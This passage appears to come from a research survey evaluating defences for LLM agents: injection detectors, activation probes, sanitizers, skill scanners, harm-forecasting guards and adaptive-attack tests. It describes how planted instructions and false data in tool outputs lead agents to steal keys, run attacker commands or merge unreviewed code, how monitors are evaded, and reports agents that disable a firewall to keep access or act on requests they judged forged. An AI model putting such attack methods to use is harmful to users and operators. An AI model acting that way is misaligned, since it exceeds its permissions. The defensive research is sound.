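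Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, but Liu found none of the three benchmarks' attacks in the five public collections of planted instructions its developers had used. Much like the agent benchmarks, these collections put the instructions inside documents and tool responses. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that are similar in form to its training inputs. The results for the two audited detectors fit this conclusion, but detectors also differ in age, size and design, and nobody outside the companies can check the other thirteen. Prompt Guard 2 does fairly well on both agent benchmarks without any stated training on agent data.

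### Harmless twins and the choice of threshold

Kale and Vishwanath found a similar flaw in tests of probes, which read the agent model's internal activations. They collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs for each of six open models. The usual test compares the moment just after the agent reads the injected text with the other moments in runs that contain an attack. The attacks tend to appear at predictable points in the conversation and make the tool output longer, so a probe can pass the test by learning the position and length of the injected outputs.

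To measure this shortcut, they trained a simple classifier on seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest output. It had no access to the text or the activations, but its AUROC was still between 0.91 and 0.98. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1.

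They then gave each attack three harmless counterparts at the same point in the same task.

- The clean twin comes from a run without the injection.
- The look-alike has the attack's formatting, but the message only says, for example, that a meeting has moved to Friday.
- The harmless instruction addresses a human reader, for example asking them to bring a laptop to a workshop.

At the default threshold of 0.5, probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80 per cent of the twins, 98 per cent of the look-alikes and 90 per cent of the harmless instructions. Adding twins, look-alikes, other clean moments and unformatted attacks to the training data reduced these figures to 17, 11 and 33 per cent. Both kinds of probe had an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher on the usual test, so the test didn't reveal the difference.

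This improvement matters less with a stricter threshold. The next table gives medians over the six models. It counts only attacks that the agent carried out, which is a more useful measure than Liu's count of all injected outputs. "Standard" means the usual training data, and "matched" means the extended data. Kale and Vishwanath assume that one output in a hundred carries an attack.

| Application | Threshold | Successful attacks caught, standard | Successful attacks caught, matched | Outputs flagged per million, standard | Outputs flagged per million, matched |
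|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | Default | 100% | 99% | 315,000 | 74,000 |
| Used in training | Flags 1% of normal outputs in the training applications | 79% | 95% | 20,000 | 21,000 |
| Used in training | Flags 1% of this application's normal outputs | 86% | 94% | 18,000 | 31,000 |
| New | Default | 100% | 88% | 290,000 | 41,000 |
| New | Flags 1% of normal outputs in the training applications | 80% | 82% | 60,000 | 37,000 |
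| New | Flags 1% of this application's normal outputs | 87% | 74% | 23,000 | 21,000 |

The default threshold sends many outputs to a slower second check. In new applications, the standard probe with a threshold set on the application's own outputs caught more successful attacks than the matched probe, while sending almost the same number of outputs to the second check. Kale and Vishwanath explain that this threshold is above most clean twins' scores, which hides much of the shortcut. The matched probe did better in familiar applications, but most of its gain at the training threshold came from a different classifier, which caught 91 per cent without the additional data.

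Results also differed widely between models, which the medians don't show. When Kale and Vishwanath allowed 5 per cent of the twins to be flagged, the matched probe caught 96 per cent of all attacks in new applications for Qwen3-8B but only 31 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. Training on three applications instead of two did not help. Even in applications it was trained on, the probe may have caught some attacks by recognising the attacker's account, because AgentDojo reuses one account per application, which a real attacker would not do.

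A filter that counts words and word pairs caught 87 per cent of successful attacks in new applications when its threshold was set on the application's own outputs. With the training threshold, it caught 38 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the probe. A developer who can collect normal outputs before deployment may therefore not need access to the model's activations, at least against attacks as uniform as AgentDojo's.

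### Rewriting outputs and checking where actions go

The experiments in *SPILLWAY* test a sanitizer together with a second control that checks the recipient or account of each action. The check relies on the structure of tool outputs. For example, an email's sender arrives in its own field, whereas an attacker normally writes in free text, such as the body.

1. When a tool that only reads data returns a result, SPILLWAY stores the identities in its structured fields, such as senders, channel members and payment recipients.
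2. The sanitizer removes text that matches its rules for instructions before the agent reads the output, and keeps a record of what it removed.
3. When the agent proposes an action, ordinary code looks for recipients or accounts that appear in tool outputs but not in the user's request. It allows them only if they are among the stored identities and don't also appear in free text, or if a fixed rule covers them.
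4. A language model can restore some refused actions, for example when the user asked the agent to send a report to an address given in meeting notes. It can't restore an action whose target lies in the removed text.

SPILLWAY's developers ran the standard AgentDojo attack against three models in all four applications. Without protection, attacks succeeded in an average of 31 per cent of cases. With SPILLWAY, none of the 2,847 attacks succeeded, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at 0.1 per cent if the cases are independent. Under attack, the agent completed 47 per cent of the user's tasks with SPILLWAY and 42 per cent without it. When there was no attack, the figures were 52 and 54 per cent.

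These results are much weaker evidence for the sanitizer than for the target check. One of the sanitizer's rules matches the tags and the "important message" wording of AgentDojo's standard template, so it is expected to remove that template. In component tests on one model, the target check stopped every attack without the sanitizer. Adding the sanitizer mainly helped the agent finish its work, with gains of about 10 percentage points in two of the four applications. No test used the sanitizer alone, so it is unknown how many attacks would succeed if a harness relied only on rewriting.

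The sanitizer matters once the language model can restore refused actions. When the user asked the agent to pay a bill and no sanitizer was running, the model approved a transfer to the attacker's account. When used, the sanitizer removed the text containing the account number, so the model was never asked to approve the transfer.

The target check also needs word lists fitted to its tools, which it uses to identify which tools read or write and which arguments name a target. SPILLWAY's developers listed 19 argument names for AgentDojo and added 6 for another benchmark, AgentDyn. A company with different tools would need its own lists.

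Other attacks test how well SPILLWAY's rules generalise, although none was adapted to SPILLWAY. An earlier version let through four (about 1 per cent) of 389 attacks that a program had optimised against a different defence. The developers used four attacks from this set as examples for new rules, and the final version let none through. On two further sets of 144 attacks, which the developers had not used for the rules, 1.4 per cent succeeded in one and none in the other. Attacks written by a model trained for the purpose succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 57 per cent without protection.

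A more serious gap would arise if an attacker could write in the structured fields, for example by sending the email from their own address. SPILLWAY's developers tried this in 126 cases and no attack succeeded, but only one succeeded without protection, so the test barely challenged the defence. The check also cannot stop harmful content sent to a legitimate recipient. The planted note in the running example has no recipient, so a check on targets seems to offer little protection against it.

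### A delay of ten seconds

SPILLWAY adds less than half a second per task because it rarely calls a model. AgentWatcher calls one for every check. A single check took 8.2 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, and its developers give a figure of around 10 seconds in practice. Checking every call in a task with 100 tool calls would add roughly 15 minutes.

They therefore advise running AgentWatcher only before risky actions, such as shell commands, pushes to a code repository or the use of access keys, and not when the agent reads a file or runs tests. This is possible because AgentWatcher checks tool outputs when the agent proposes an action, rather than on entry. It uses attention to find the three passages, each about 210 tokens long, that seem to have influenced the action most. A second model then judges these passages by written rules.

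On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 22 to at most 1 per cent, while the share of completed tasks fell only from 73 to 71 per cent. In the same test, the agent completed 71 per cent of the harmless tasks with PIGuard, whereas Liu counts 60 per cent of tasks as blocked with that detector. The two tests probably differ in which text they give to the detector and what happens after an alarm, so figures from different papers are hard to compare even when the detector and the benchmark are the same.

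In the running example, writing a line to a notes file looks like routine work, so selective scanning might not trigger AgentWatcher until the release command two weeks later. By then the line looks like a team rule. Even an earlier check might fail, because one of AgentWatcher's rules treats content from a source named in the user's task as harmless, and the developer asked the agent to read that issue. The rule avoids many false alarms, but it removes protection where an agent most needs it, in sources that the user has chosen and strangers can edit.

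### Scanning packages before use

A developer might avoid delays during a task by scanning add-ons once, before anyone installs them. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and documents that teach an agent to do a certain kind of work. The benchmark has 91 tasks with a malicious skill and 50 with a harmless one. Each scanner received the complete package but no data from running it.

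| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged, of 91 | Harmless skills flagged, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, a service that combines antivirus programs | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco's fixed rules | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench, fixed rules | 31 | 7 |
| MalBench, with a language model | 44 | 3 |
| SkillScan, with a language model | 50 | 4 |
| AgentTrap's own judge, a language model | 80 | 2 |

Antivirus programs look for known files, addresses and byte patterns, but many of these skills describe the harmful step in plain language as part of a normal procedure. The scanners that use a language model can recognise some of these descriptions.

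AgentTrap's own judge did much better than the others, but Zhuang and colleagues wrote its instructions and built 81 of the 91 malicious skills. Its score may reflect this overlap, much as PIGuard's BIPIA score reflects its training data. Two false alarms in 50 are also compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 per cent. That rate would be far too high for a scanner that reads every tool output, but it may be acceptable for one that runs once per installation, because the errors don't add up over a task.

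Zhuang and colleagues conclude that agents also need protection while they run, since even the best existing scanner missed 41 malicious skills. In their tests without a scanner, between 17 and 75 of the 91 attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the software around it. But they didn't test any scanner on the skills' outputs, so the benchmark doesn't show that scanning on entry would have caught those 41 skills.

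A scanner that checks tool outputs on entry would probably miss some attacks hidden in packages. For example, a helper script might secretly copy access keys while it formats a document. A package scanner can read the script itself, but a scanner on entry receives only what the script prints, which may be a harmless message that the document is ready.

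## Experiments on forecasting harm before execution

A scanner judges text that a tool has already returned, while a forecaster predicts the outcome of an action that hasn't run yet. Experiments on forecasting therefore need to measure both whether the forecasts are right and whether they make the agent act more safely. These results can differ because the agent may ignore a correct warning, and a wrong warning can raise the safety score by keeping the agent from doing anything.

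Several groups built such forecasters in 2026. The SafePred, SafeMCP and DreamGuard papers report large gains over other guards. A different group then varied how agents receive and use forecasts, and found smaller and much less consistent gains.

### From forecast to decision

In *SafePred* (2026), Chen, Liao and colleagues describe a guard for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one of their cases, an agent changes the computer's main Python version to get a project running. The project then works, so a guard that checks only the current step would probably allow the change. But other programs that need the old version stop working.

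Before each action, SafePred gives a language model the screen's contents as text, the proposed action, the user's task, a set of safety rules and up to seven earlier steps. The model predicts what will immediately change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task. It also lists the rules the action would break, and fixed code turns this list into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action. Chen and colleagues chose not to simulate a series of future screens because they consider such simulations unreliable.

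SafeMCP, by Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), works at the server that supplies the agent's tools. It predicts the state a tool call would lead to and classifies that state as safe, unsafe or critical. In a critical state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but some available tool could cause serious harm. SafeMCP blocks calls that would lead to an unsafe state. After a call that leads to a critical state, it removes the dangerous tools from the list the agent receives next. In one example, an agent with administrator access would switch off the firewall to keep that access. Once SafeMCP removes the tool for doing this, the agent configures a specific port instead.

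*SeerGuard* (2026) applies forecasting to agents that operate a phone. It screens the user's instruction for malicious intent, then forecasts what each proposed action would do. *JANUS* (2026) trains a single model on simulated runs to recognise present risks and to predict later ones from the first part of a run.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts numbers instead of text. It uses a small neural network that condenses the run so far into a fixed set of values and predicts how the proposed action would change them. It then uses the predicted values to compute one score for immediate harm and another for risk that has built up over several steps. The second score is meant for cases such as an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they expose the file. DreamGuard can let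 an action through, hold it or block it, but it can't give the agent an explanation of what would go wrong, because nobody can read this kind of forecast.

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a guard model that makes no explicit forecast. The model reads the user's request, the earlier steps and the proposed tool call, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call stems from an attack and whether the call is safe. The agent receives the judgment and can choose a different call. Some forecasting is still implicit, because a model can hardly judge a deletion unsafe without some idea of what the deletion would do.

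### Results reported by the developers

The table compares three forecasting guards with guards that judge the proposed action without a forecast. The SafePred experiments used 100 desktop tasks from two categories of the OS-Harm benchmark and 84 tasks from WASP, which plants instructions on GitHub and Reddit pages. In ToolEmu, described earlier, a language model simulates the tools. SafetyDrift contains recorded runs in which risk accumulates over several steps.

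| Test and measure | No guard | Guard without a forecast | Guard with a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm, tasks that complied with the safety rules | 87% | 93% (HarmonyGuard) | 99% (SafePred) |
| OS-Harm, tasks completed | 22% | 24% | 35% |
| WASP, tasks that complied with the safety rules | 55% | 93% (HarmonyGuard) | 98% (SafePred) |
| WASP, tasks completed | 63% | 76% | 98% |
| ToolEmu with GPT-4o, safety rate | 42% | 81% (AgentMonitor) | 99% (SafeMCP) |
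| ToolEmu with GPT-4o, utility rate | 25% | 22% | 22% |
| SafetyDrift, unsafe runs flagged | – | 89% (GuardAgent) | 96% (DreamGuard) |
| SafetyDrift, harmless runs flagged | – | 67% | 4% |

SafePred improved both safety and task completion, which is unusual for a guard. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the guard on the newer Qwen3-Max. Part of the gain in task completion probably comes from a more capable model explaining mistakes and correcting the plan. HarmonyGuard, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, also ran on Qwen3-Max and gave feedback, so it is a fairly good comparison.

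Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller forecaster, with 8 billion parameters, on about 1,400 forecasts by larger models, but it helped less. With it, the agent complied in 94 per cent of OS-Harm tasks and completed 23 per cent, almost the same as without a guard. The training forecasts also came from OS-Harm, so results on unfamiliar tasks could be worse.

The ToolEmu comparison favours SafeMCP in one respect, because Wang and colleagues let it intervene while the agent was working but scored most other guards on recorded runs. They argue that this makes no difference for a guard that can only end a run. That seems right, but a guard whose feedback lets the agent try something else cannot change what the agent does in a recorded run.

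On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests, every guard ran while the agent was acting. SafeMCP reduced GPT-4o's score on harmful requests from 0.51 to 0.17 and its score on harmless ones only from 0.79 to 0.76. Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, reduced the harmful score to 0.02 but also lowered the harmless score to 0.60. SafeMCP therefore let more harm through but disrupted much less legitimate work. Its training used tools from both ToolEmu and AgentHarm, though with different tasks. On Agent-SafetyBench, an unfamiliar benchmark, it raised the average safety score from 31 to 78 per cent.

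DreamGuard's result on SafetyDrift looks the most impressive, but the percentages suggest a test set of only about 27 unsafe and 27 harmless runs, so one run would shift a rate by nearly 4 points. Lin and colleagues also trained the guard and set its thresholds on other runs from SafetyDrift. With the same thresholds on three other benchmarks, it flagged 74 to 77 per cent of unsafe runs and 10 to 29 per cent of harmless ones. The 29 per cent was on AgentDojo, where AgentDoG-1.5, a guard that does not forecast, flagged as many unsafe runs but only 20 per cent of harmless ones.

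On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful step in 96 per cent of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. On ASSE-Security, which contains mostly immediate harms such as data leaks, it intervened before the first harmful step in 35 per cent.

ToolSafe shows that a guard can do well without an explicit forecast. Mou and colleagues report that feedback from their guard reduced harmful tool calls by 65 per cent on average and improved the completion of harmless tasks under injection attacks by about 10 per cent. The guard flagged 89 per cent of the unsafe steps in AgentDojo and, judging by its accuracy, about 7 per cent of the safe ones. GPT-4o in the same role flagged every unsafe step but also about 62 per cent of the safe ones. These rates aren't comparable with DreamGuard's because Lin and colleagues count whole runs, and a guard has ten chances to raise an alarm in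 a ten-step run.

### Removing the forecast

Complete guards differ in their rules, training and feedback, so a better score doesn't show that the forecast caused it. Removing only the forecast from a guard is a more informative test.

SafePred is mainly meant to prevent delayed harm, such as from a password that an agent stores in plain text. Chen and colleagues selected 44 OS-Harm tasks with such risks. Their percentages correspond to GPT-4o complying in 41 of these tasks without a guard and in all 44 with SafePred. It completed 10 tasks without a guard and, as the paper's other figures imply, 11 with SafePred. The paper gives a completion rate of 35 per cent with SafePred, but this repeats the result for all 100 tasks. When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term forecast, the agent complied in and completed as many tasks as it had without a guard.

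The forecast therefore seems to have changed the outcome in only three tasks. A general safety warning in the agent's instructions also led to compliance in all 44 tasks, but the agent then completed only one. OS-Harm may be too easy a test on this point, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks rarely represent delayed harm.

Several guards also labelled single steps from WASP as safe or unsafe. SafePred labelled 90.6 per cent correctly and wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of the safe steps. The best guards without a forecast were almost as accurate. One of them, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, labelled 89.4 per cent correctly and wrongly flagged only 2.5 per cent of the safe steps. Most WASP attacks take effect immediately, so a forecast helps less there.

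In DreamGuard, the forecast mainly prevents false alarms. When Lin and colleagues scored the current state instead of the predicted one on ASSE-Security, the share of unsafe runs flagged fell only from 77 to 76 per cent, but the share of harmless runs flagged rose from 10 to 25 per cent. Preventing these false alarms is a considerable benefit because they add up quickly over a long task.

When Wang and colleagues left out the first stage of SafeMCP's training, the safety rate on ToolEmu with GPT-4o-mini fell from 98 to 80 per cent. In that stage the guard learns both to forecast the next state and to list unsafe steps that could follow, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

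### Forecasts as advice and as a gate

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three arrangements.

- Without forecasts, the agent acts under the environment's ordinary permissions.
- With forecasts as advice, the agent can ask a world model about an action it is considering and is free to ignore the answer.
- With forecasts as a gate, the harness has the world model check each eligible action. If the predicted risk is too high, the harness refuses the action, and the agent has to propose another one that passes the same check.

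The forecaster worked much as in SafePred, and by default the same model was both agent and forecaster. The first environment, HarnessAudit, contains digital workflows with rules on which tools and data an agent may use and where information may go. Its safety adherence score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each violation, while its completion score gives partial credit. The second, IS-Bench, simulates household tasks. It measures how often the agent reaches the goal and how often it does so with all safety checks confirmed.

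Each cell gives the results without forecasts, with advice and with a gate, in that order.

| Agent's model | Safety adherence, digital | Task completion, digital | Household tasks completed (%) | Household tasks completed safely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 / 73.40 / 85.10 | 83.63 / 84.42 / 82.41 | 77.64 / 77.64 / 77.64 | 22.98 / 24.22 / 22.36 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 / 70.12 / 72.20 | 88.07 / 88.21 / 88.16 | 96.18 / 96.80 / 92.55 | 20.38 / 20.00 / 32.98 |
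| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 / 62.54 / 74.50 | 85.69 / 84.22 / 77.26 | 98.68 / 96.64 / 94.23 | 28.29 / 28.86 / 21.15 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 / 75.12 / 78.29 | 89.81 / 83.31 / 85.15 | 97.50 / 95.00 / 94.00 | 27.50 / 22.00 / 26.00 |

In the digital workflows, the gate improved safety adherence by 3 to 10 points for all four models. This is more favourable to forecasting than the paper's title suggests. The gate lowered task completion by 8 points for GLM-5.3-Flash and 5 points for GPT-5.6-Terra, and by almost nothing for the other two. In the household tasks, the gate helped only Gemini-3.7-Flash.

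Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues measured Qwen3.5-27B's adherence without forecasts for three separate comparisons, and it ranged from 76.81 to 78.79. The household results seem to vary more. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for advice there, so the content of the forecasts cannot explain why its safe completion rate was 5.5 points lower when advice was available.

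Advice gave no reliable benefit. It reduced Qwen3.5-27B's digital safety adherence by 3.4 points, and by 5.9 points when Gemini-3.7-Flash made the forecasts and 4.8 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. A decline in all three comparisons is unlikely to be due to chance. Agents asked for advice in 25 to 47 per cent of the digital workflows, depending on the model. After asking, they changed their next action about nine times out of ten, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20 per cent.

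The gate also used many more tokens. An average digital task took about 135,000 tokens without forecasts, 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with the gate. The gate therefore multiplied token use by 6.3 on digital tasks, and it multiplied it by 3.2 on household tasks. Every check sends the history and the rules to the forecaster again, and every refusal leads to a new proposal and another check.

Other designs need much less computation. SafePred reports that token use per task rose from 133,000 to 248,000 and time per task from 79 to 233 seconds. HarmonyGuard, which makes no forecast, took just as long. DreamGuard needs about 25 milliseconds per check because its network is small.

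SafeMCP reduced the estimated total cost of the ToolEmu runs from $2.42 to $1.50. The agent called its expensive model 382 times instead of 584, and the small guard model cost only 2 cents. These savings depend on the agent doing less, so they are weak evidence of what SafeMCP would save on tasks in which no dangerous tool comes up.

### Risks several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues then tested the forecasts separately, on recorded runs. The forecaster received the run up to some point, the next action and sometimes the full safety rules. It had to predict whether that action and each one after it would be risky, up to six actions in the digital workflows and three in the household tasks. They tested seven forecasting models.

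Overall accuracy was often high even when a forecaster missed many risky actions, because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a forecaster that labels every action safe is right 95 per cent of the time but detects none of the risky ones. Recall, the share of risky actions that the forecaster identifies, is a better measure for a guard. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, kept a fairly stable recall in the digital workflows when it judged each future action directly, and some household results recovered at the third action.

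The task is hard because the forecaster has to predict the agent's next three actions before it can predict the risk of the fourth. The test also requires it to identify which action will cause the harm. If it predicts a leak at the third action and the leak happens at the fourth, it is wrong at both positions, although its warning would have been useful to a guard. DreamGuard's measure of early intervention counts any warning before the harm, which may partly explain its better results.

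Six actions is also a short horizon for some attacks. In the running example, the keys are stolen two weeks after the note is planted, in a different session. None of these tests measures whether a forecaster could connect the two events.

### Corrupted forecasts

A gate could improve safety because the agent learns from the forecasts or merely because the harness refuses some actions. To find out which, Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts in six ways before the harness and the agent received them. In the first four versions, they deleted the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, replaced it with neutral filler, or damaged its key words. In the fifth, they reversed the forecast so that risky actions appeared safe and safe ones appeared risky. In the sixth, they replaced the forecast with the observed result of running the action on a separate copy, which is the staging approach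 described earlier.

| Feedback for Qwen3.5-27B in the digital workflows | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.81 | 83.63 |
| Gate with the normal forecast | 85.10 | 82.41 |
| Gate with an unrelated explanation | 88.56 | 71.92 |
| Gate with the forecast reversed | 90.13 | 13.67 |
| Gate with the result from a copy | 84.71 | 78.30 |

With an unrelated explanation, the agent was slightly safer than with the real one but completed much less. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains need not come from a faithful use of the forecast. This holds for the explanation, but deleting, replacing or damaging it left the original judgment of "risky" or "not risky" in place, so the gate could still refuse actions based on a genuine forecast. The result suggests that the judgment accounts for the safety gains and that the explanation helps the agent find an acceptable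 alternative.

Only the reversed forecast gave the gate a false judgment, and it produced the highest safety score. Most actions are harmless, so a reversed gate mostly blocks harmless actions, and an agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, the reversed gate scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion.

GLM-5.3-Flash also became safer and less productive when the explanation was missing, unrelated or damaged. With the same changes, Gemini-3.7-Flash became both less safe and less productive, so it seems to have used the explanations.

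Running the action on a copy didn't prevent every violation either. The copy shows what one action does, but a later action may still break a rule, and the available checks may not cover every rule. For Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash, safety was about the same with observed results as with forecasts. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, safety rose from 72 with forecasts to 82 with observed results, with no loss in task completion. Forecasting may therefore be the worse option where a harness can run the action on a copy first.

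### Recognising a risk without stopping

Some agents foresee a danger without a forecaster. In one such household run, the agent reasoned that it should switch off an electric fan before cleaning it, and did so. But a forecast can give an agent false confidence. In one of the digital workflows, an agent had drafted a compliance report and asked for advice because filing it could not be undone. The forecaster predicted no risk, and the agent took this as approval and filed the report. The evaluation recorded a violation of an access rule.

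In another household run, an agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator had no way to switch it off. The agent then proposed the same action again. The forecaster still mentioned the live strip but put the risk at 0.45, below the 0.7 threshold, so the gate allowed the action. The run failed the safety check.

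The hazard was the same both times, so the forecaster's scores were inconsistent. The threshold was also too high for this kind of action. If the score is a probability, then under the blocking formula given earlier, a threshold of 0.7 is justified only if a needless refusal is more than twice as bad as the accident.

In other experiments, agents acted despite their own warning signs. In *APEX-Harm* (2026), agents inspected a file too late to prevent harm, or ran it although the inspection had failed. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, models called a request forged but executed it anyway. A better forecast would not fix these failures, because the agent already had a reason to stop. The harness has to enforce the order of steps, for example by refusing to run a file until an inspection has succeeded.

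### Why the results differ

SafePred offers the best chance to compare, because three groups have tested it or a design based on it.

| Who ran the test | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SafePred's developers | OS-Harm and WASP | Compliance rose from 87 to 99% and from 55 to 98% |
| DreamGuard's developers | Recorded runs from SafetyDrift, AgentDojo, ASB and ASSE-Security | SafePred flagged 37, 34, 38 and 15% of unsafe runs |
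| Zhao and colleagues, with a gate based on SafePred | HarnessAudit | Adherence rose by 3 to 10 points |

Part of the gap comes from what each group counted. One group counted a task as compliant even if the agent behaved well without help, as it did in 87 per cent of OS-Harm tasks, while the other counted a run as flagged only if the guard raised an alarm. SafePred is also meant to correct an agent's plan during a task, which it can't do on recorded runs.

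The safety rules probably matter as well. Chen and colleagues took the rules for each benchmark from the paper that introduced it, so the forecaster knew what the evaluation would treat as harm. Zhao and colleagues found that access to the full rules can improve a forecaster's recall. A company that deploys an agent has to write its own rules and will surely overlook some. Chen and colleagues also say that unclear rules limit their guard, even when it predicts the next state correctly.

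SafePred and DreamGuard also each performed best in tests run by their own developers, who had an interest in that result. DreamGuard's developers had little reason to find the best settings for a rival. Zhao and colleagues didn't promote a guard of their own, which makes their results somewhat more credible, but their experiment lacks an important control, a gate that reviews each action without forecasting. They compared a gate that uses forecasts only with having no added gate, so some or all of the improvement may come from having a model take a second look at each action rather than from the forecasts.

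A gate with a judge like ToolSafe's would be a suitable control in the same workflows. Until someone runs that test, the closest evidence is SafePred's comparison with HarmonyGuard, in which both guards ran on the same model and gave the agent feedback. With SafePred, which adds a forecast, the agent complied in six more of the 100 OS-Harm tasks and four more of the 84 WASP tasks than with HarmonyGuard.

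## Tests with adaptive attackers and with several defences at once

Most of the experiments described so far used attacks written before the test and examined one defence at a time. A real attacker can study a defence first, and a developer will often install several. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that Nasr and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), used adaptive attacks to overcome twelve published defences, although the original papers for most of them had reported almost no successful attacks.

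Repeated attempts also help an attacker. The same paper cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where adaptive attacks succeeded in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the last figure would be 99 per cent. The model therefore seems to resist some attacks consistently and to fail against others after a few tries. Similarly, an extra layer of defence helps only if it stops attacks that the others miss.

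### A rule-based gate outside the model

Progent uses ordinary code to check each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. A language model writes those rules and can loosen them as the agent reads tool outputs. LaunchSafe Research tested Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. LaunchSafe belongs to a company that builds its own security tools on this kind of design. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B both ran the agent and wrote Progent's rules. The test used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications and repeated everything three times. The adaptive attack targeted the model that writes the rules.

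| Application | Attacks succeeding, no defence | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent stopped most attacks, and the adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard one. But the adaptive attack may have been weak. LaunchSafe suggests that the attack's wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey, and the experiment did not run the adaptive attack without Progent, which would have shown how strong it was. The workspace tasks don't test the defence, because the agent ignored the planted text there even without protection.

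With Progent, the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about fifteen times as many model calls. Part of the drop in completed tasks may come from letting a small model write the rules. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) cites the Progent developers' own test with GPT-4o, in which the agent completed 61 per cent of tasks under attack with Progent and 54 per cent without it.

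Progent was the only mechanism outside the model that LaunchSafe tested, and it did not fail. The paper compares CaMeL and five other such mechanisms using only their developers' descriptions and results. CaMeL's developers had already found two indirect ways their system could leak data. LaunchSafe also leaves open whether an attacker could succeed using only actions the rules already allow.

### False data without instructions

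An attacker can get an agent to misuse a permitted action without giving it any instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes planted text that the model mistakes for trusted data, such as the name of a comment's author. In the running example, a careful developer might tell the agent to apply only fixes from the project's maintainers. The tracker correctly records a stranger as the author of the planted text, but the model reads part of that text as a maintainer's comment. The agent then follows the developer's instruction and applies the stranger's fix as if a maintainer had written it.

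Such attacks made Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI run an attacker's command or merge a code change they had never reviewed, and made three web agents click a button the attacker had chosen. The coding agents asked the user for approval first, but the reasons they gave repeated the false data. Claude in Chrome also asked before clicking, but didn't show which button it would click.

Choi and colleagues then added 108 attacks of this kind to AgentDojo, with GPT-5.2 as the agent's model. The benchmark's 935 attacks with instructions succeeded at most 0.7 per cent of the time, whichever defence was in use. The attacks with false data succeeded much more often.

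| Defence | What it does | Attacks with false data that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Scans text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Judges whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the task before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable code to each field's name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without flow rules | Separates the planning model from the reading model | 25.0% |
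| CaMeL with flow rules | Also restricts where untrusted values may go | 23.1% |
| Progent | Checks tool names and arguments | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 108 attacks without instructions, compared with 35 per cent of those with instructions. AlignmentCheck let 94 of the 108 through and referred 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one of the 14. It found little wrong because the agent was still working on the user's task. Progent did much worse against these attacks than against ordinary injections because its rules often allowed the corrupted arguments.

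CaMeL's flow rules added little because a bug dropped the label marking data as untrusted when the reading model extracted a value from a tool output. The strict version stopped every attack, which is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 3 per cent. But with it the agent completed only 36.5 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 81.4 per cent with Progent, 83.3 per cent with random field names and 86.5 per cent without a defence.

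Removing the false data is difficult because the model can mistake many characters for the structure of a record. In a separate test of six models without an agent, Choi and colleagues stripped brackets, quotation marks and similar characters from text that outsiders could have written. This also altered web addresses and file paths, which contain these characters, so the models answered fewer harmless questions correctly.

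| Data | Attack success before | Attack success after | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured records, such as emails | 31–43% | 0–3% | 81–85% | 68–72% |
| Web pages | 33–100% | 0–27% | 98–100% | 67–81% |

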